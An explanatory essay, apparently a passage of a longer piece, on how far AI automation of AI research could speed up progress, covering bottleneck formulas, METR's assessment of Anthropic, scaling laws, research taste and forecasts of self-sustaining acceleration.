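Anthropic's figure that AI "leads" 26% of its research and development should not be used as f, which would imply a speed-up of only 1.3. The 26% is a share of the work Anthropic does now, including extra jobs, whereas f is a share of the time the work would have taken without AI. The 26% also leaves out work that AI speeds up without leading, and it doesn't measure s. If a task used to take ten hours and a person still spends two hours supervising the AI that leads it, the task is at most five times as fast.

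METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives another rough check. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With s at 50, the formula gives that speed-up when f is about 0.48. The comparison is loose because the scores measure how good the models are, not how long projects take. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

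Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may have exaggerated, but the formula also predicts a gap between 12 and 1.9 if people get much faster at their own tasks and still have to wait for something else, such as training runs.

### Ways around the bottleneck

The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. Suppose a laboratory can choose between two kinds of project. In the first, researchers spend 20% of their time on new concepts. In the second, they spend only 2%, but make half as much progress for the same effort, so without AI the laboratory would choose the first. If AI does everything except the conceptual work 50 times as fast, the first kind speeds up 4.6 times and the second about 25 times. Because the second kind is half as productive,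 it now yields progress nearly 13 times as fast as the first kind did without AI. The laboratory would avoid most of the slowdown even if AI got no better at building theories, at least until it ran out of such projects.

Something similar could happen with computing power. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland suggests that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that depends less on large experiments. The model leaves this possibility out, which is one reason he thinks progress after full automation may be faster than the model predicts.

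Many cheap experiments can also replace one good idea. If an experienced researcher's ideas work one time in four and an AI's work one time in a hundred, the AI needs 29 attempts to match the researcher's chance of success with one, since 1 − 0.99²⁹ is about 25%. At $100 an attempt, this costs $2,900, which may be less than the cost of the researcher's time, but at $1 million an attempt it costs $29 million. More attempts don't help if success depends on a concept that the AI never proposes.

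The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time, gives some evidence of how far this substitution goes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each. METR estimated that human work on the contest costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

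METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept making progress as they spent more.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick only the low-hanging apples. The robot saves a lot of work at first but very little once those apples are gone, unless a better robot can reach higher. The agents that reduced ten alignment failures did much better by trying about 150 methods on each, perhaps because people had not yet worked on those problems so thoroughly. Trying many methods therefore seems to be a good substitute for ideas in a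 neglected area but a poor one where people have already competed hard.

### Does AI research need new theory?

The assumption so far has been that some share of AI research needs new concepts. Three of the field's biggest advances suggest that this share is small, though perhaps not zero.

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Many earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 another group had added *attention*, which lets a program take a weighted average of all the words, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The transformer kept attention but dropped the running summary, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once. Developers could then train much larger models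 on much more text.

Attention counts as a new concept because people have since used it for images, proteins and much else. But its inventors were trying to fix a weakness they could measure, and "Attention Is All You Need" supported the transformer with better translation scores from less training compute. No theory predicted that attention would work so well, and much of its value became clear only when researchers scaled it up.

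*Scaling laws* come closer to theory. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. The error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. This let developers predict a model's error before training it, and raised the new question of how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text.

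Kaplan's group thought that researchers with ten times the computing power should make a model 5.5 times as big and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same computing power. Scaling laws reorganised the field as a good theory does, but people found and corrected them by fitting curves to many training runs. An AI system that is good at experiments might well have done the same, provided it had chosen to plot those quantities against each other.

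Reinforcement learning for reasoning relied least on new concepts. OpenAI released its first model of this kind in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training one in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct answers without showing it any worked solutions, and the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71%. The underlying technique dates from the early 1990s. The main change since then was scale, which had made pretrained models good enough to succeed sometimes, so that training had correct answers to reward.

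Three famous successes are a biased sample, and ideas that worked are easy to call obvious afterwards. Someone also had to decide which idea was worth an expensive test. That decision takes research taste, which a system could have without being able to invent something like the attention mechanism.

Suppose AI research needs a concept as important as attention every three years, and people spend six months of that time finding it. If AI does the other 30 months of work 50 times as fast, the three-year cycle shortens to under seven months.

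Most other progress has come in smaller steps. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress. Choosing which web pages to train on can take skill and patience, but it seldom requires a new theory.

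### The price of scoring an idea

New concepts are also easier to test in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians have no agreed score for a definition, but someone who invents a new kind of attention can train two models that differ only in their attention mechanism and compare their errors. An AI system that can't tell a deep concept from a shallow one could still keep whatever lowers the error.

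The experiments require computing power, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little computing, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, where a fair test may require a large training run.

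Small tests can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that pretraining algorithms improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows as well. An experiment with little computing power would show no benefit from such an improvement, even if it might be decisive at a larger scale.

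Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them each year. This eases the limit on how many experiments can be run at any given scale, though it helps less if the important experiments keep getting bigger.

*No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that artificial general intelligence will take new ideas as well as code optimisations. Naam doubts that AI can improve itself to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He points out that models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from experience. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is generally unimpressed by claims about AI's limits, but he finds these two limits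 the most plausible.

They may be right that both weaknesses call for a new concept. But anyone can measure how many examples a model needs to learn a task, so a solution would be much easier to recognise than Galois's groups were. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI agents might improve benchmark scores and still miss breakthroughs of this kind, but also that a system optimising for benchmarks could stumble on an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. The main doubt is whether a system would ever propose the right idea, and Gangloff raised the same doubt about mathematics.

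### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

When AI speeds up AI research, the better models that result can speed it up again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Their answer depends on three quantities:

1. The return on research. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources that companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. So each doubling of efficiency has made further progress about twice as expensive, and effort has had to double to keep up the pace.
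2. The gain in capability. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
3. The gain in research effort from each extra point. Hardly anyone has measured this.

The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points at least double the effective research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

To estimate the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave researchers no speed-up and that AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff had reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because (ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09. At that rate, 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half, but it needs to double to keep progress steady.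 In the simplest version of the model, the next doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last unless companies added people or chips.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply only about 1.7 times. Much of the difference could come from the assumed fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues call very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using those gains in the same calculation gives 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

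Naam also warns against assuming that AI can run the loop unaided. In OpenAI's data, models completed without help 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and the failures were independent, an agent would complete all ten only 22% of the time.

Both estimates date from September, and the loop seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic's staff reported 12-fold productivity to METR, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This increase would pass the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5 and if reported productivity were the same as research effort. The second condition is doubtful, since effort also depends on computing power for experiments, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Still, a steep recent rise could easily be missed in an average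 over 16 points.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR also concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. It is therefore unclear whether progress could keep accelerating while people still had to make those contributions.

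Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might accelerate research for a while before the gains stall. In one version of their model, training has two parts, and AI can improve only one of them. If both parts need the same amount of computing at first, making one 50 times as efficient makes the whole only 1.96 times as efficient, as in the bottleneck formula with f at 0.5. They call the result a "growth spurt". Acceleration could also be confined to narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, without much improvement in messier work. In a METR (2026) note, two of these researchers write that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

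A missing ability would do more to prevent the most extreme outcome, which is growth so fast that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines this kind of growth, which can happen only if the time for each trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation of AI needed a concept that took people two months to find, each trip would take at least two months. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this is little reassurance to anyone worried about rapid change.

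### Treating research taste as a separate ability

Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation combines all AI abilities into one number, so it can't show what happens when one of them lags behind. The AI Futures Project's model treats coding and research taste separately. In its three stages, AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without people.

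Taste here also covers learning from the results of experiments. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments a company can run, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments. For example, suppose 100 days of research consist of 50 days of coding, 30 of waiting for training runs and 20 of deciding what to try. Making the coding 50 times as fast cuts the total to 51 days, and also making the decisions 50 times as fast cuts it to about 31. If the decisions are also good enough to halve the number of training runs, the total falls to about 16.

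This is why the project expects taste to matter more than coding in the last stage, when computing power limits the number of experiments. Better taste alone could make progress accelerate faster and faster if taste improved more quickly than new ideas became harder to find. If it improved more slowly, progress would depend on getting more chips. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

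The project has since shortened its timelines in response to METR's report. The second stage ends with what the project calls a Superhuman AI Researcher. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one appearing in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says this is lower than the project's estimate.

Forecasts like these are sensitive to guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls how quickly growth in the length of tasks AI can do accelerates. METR's simpler model avoids the parameter but doesn't separate taste from software engineering, so it can't represent taste alone falling behind.

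The AI Futures Model can represent such a gap but assumes the gap will close. In the model, AI's research taste improves as companies use more computing power and better algorithms, much as its other abilities do. This assumes that taste doesn't have to be trained separately. If taste improved only when developers trained it directly, the second stage could last until someone found a good way to score taste, however fast the coding became.
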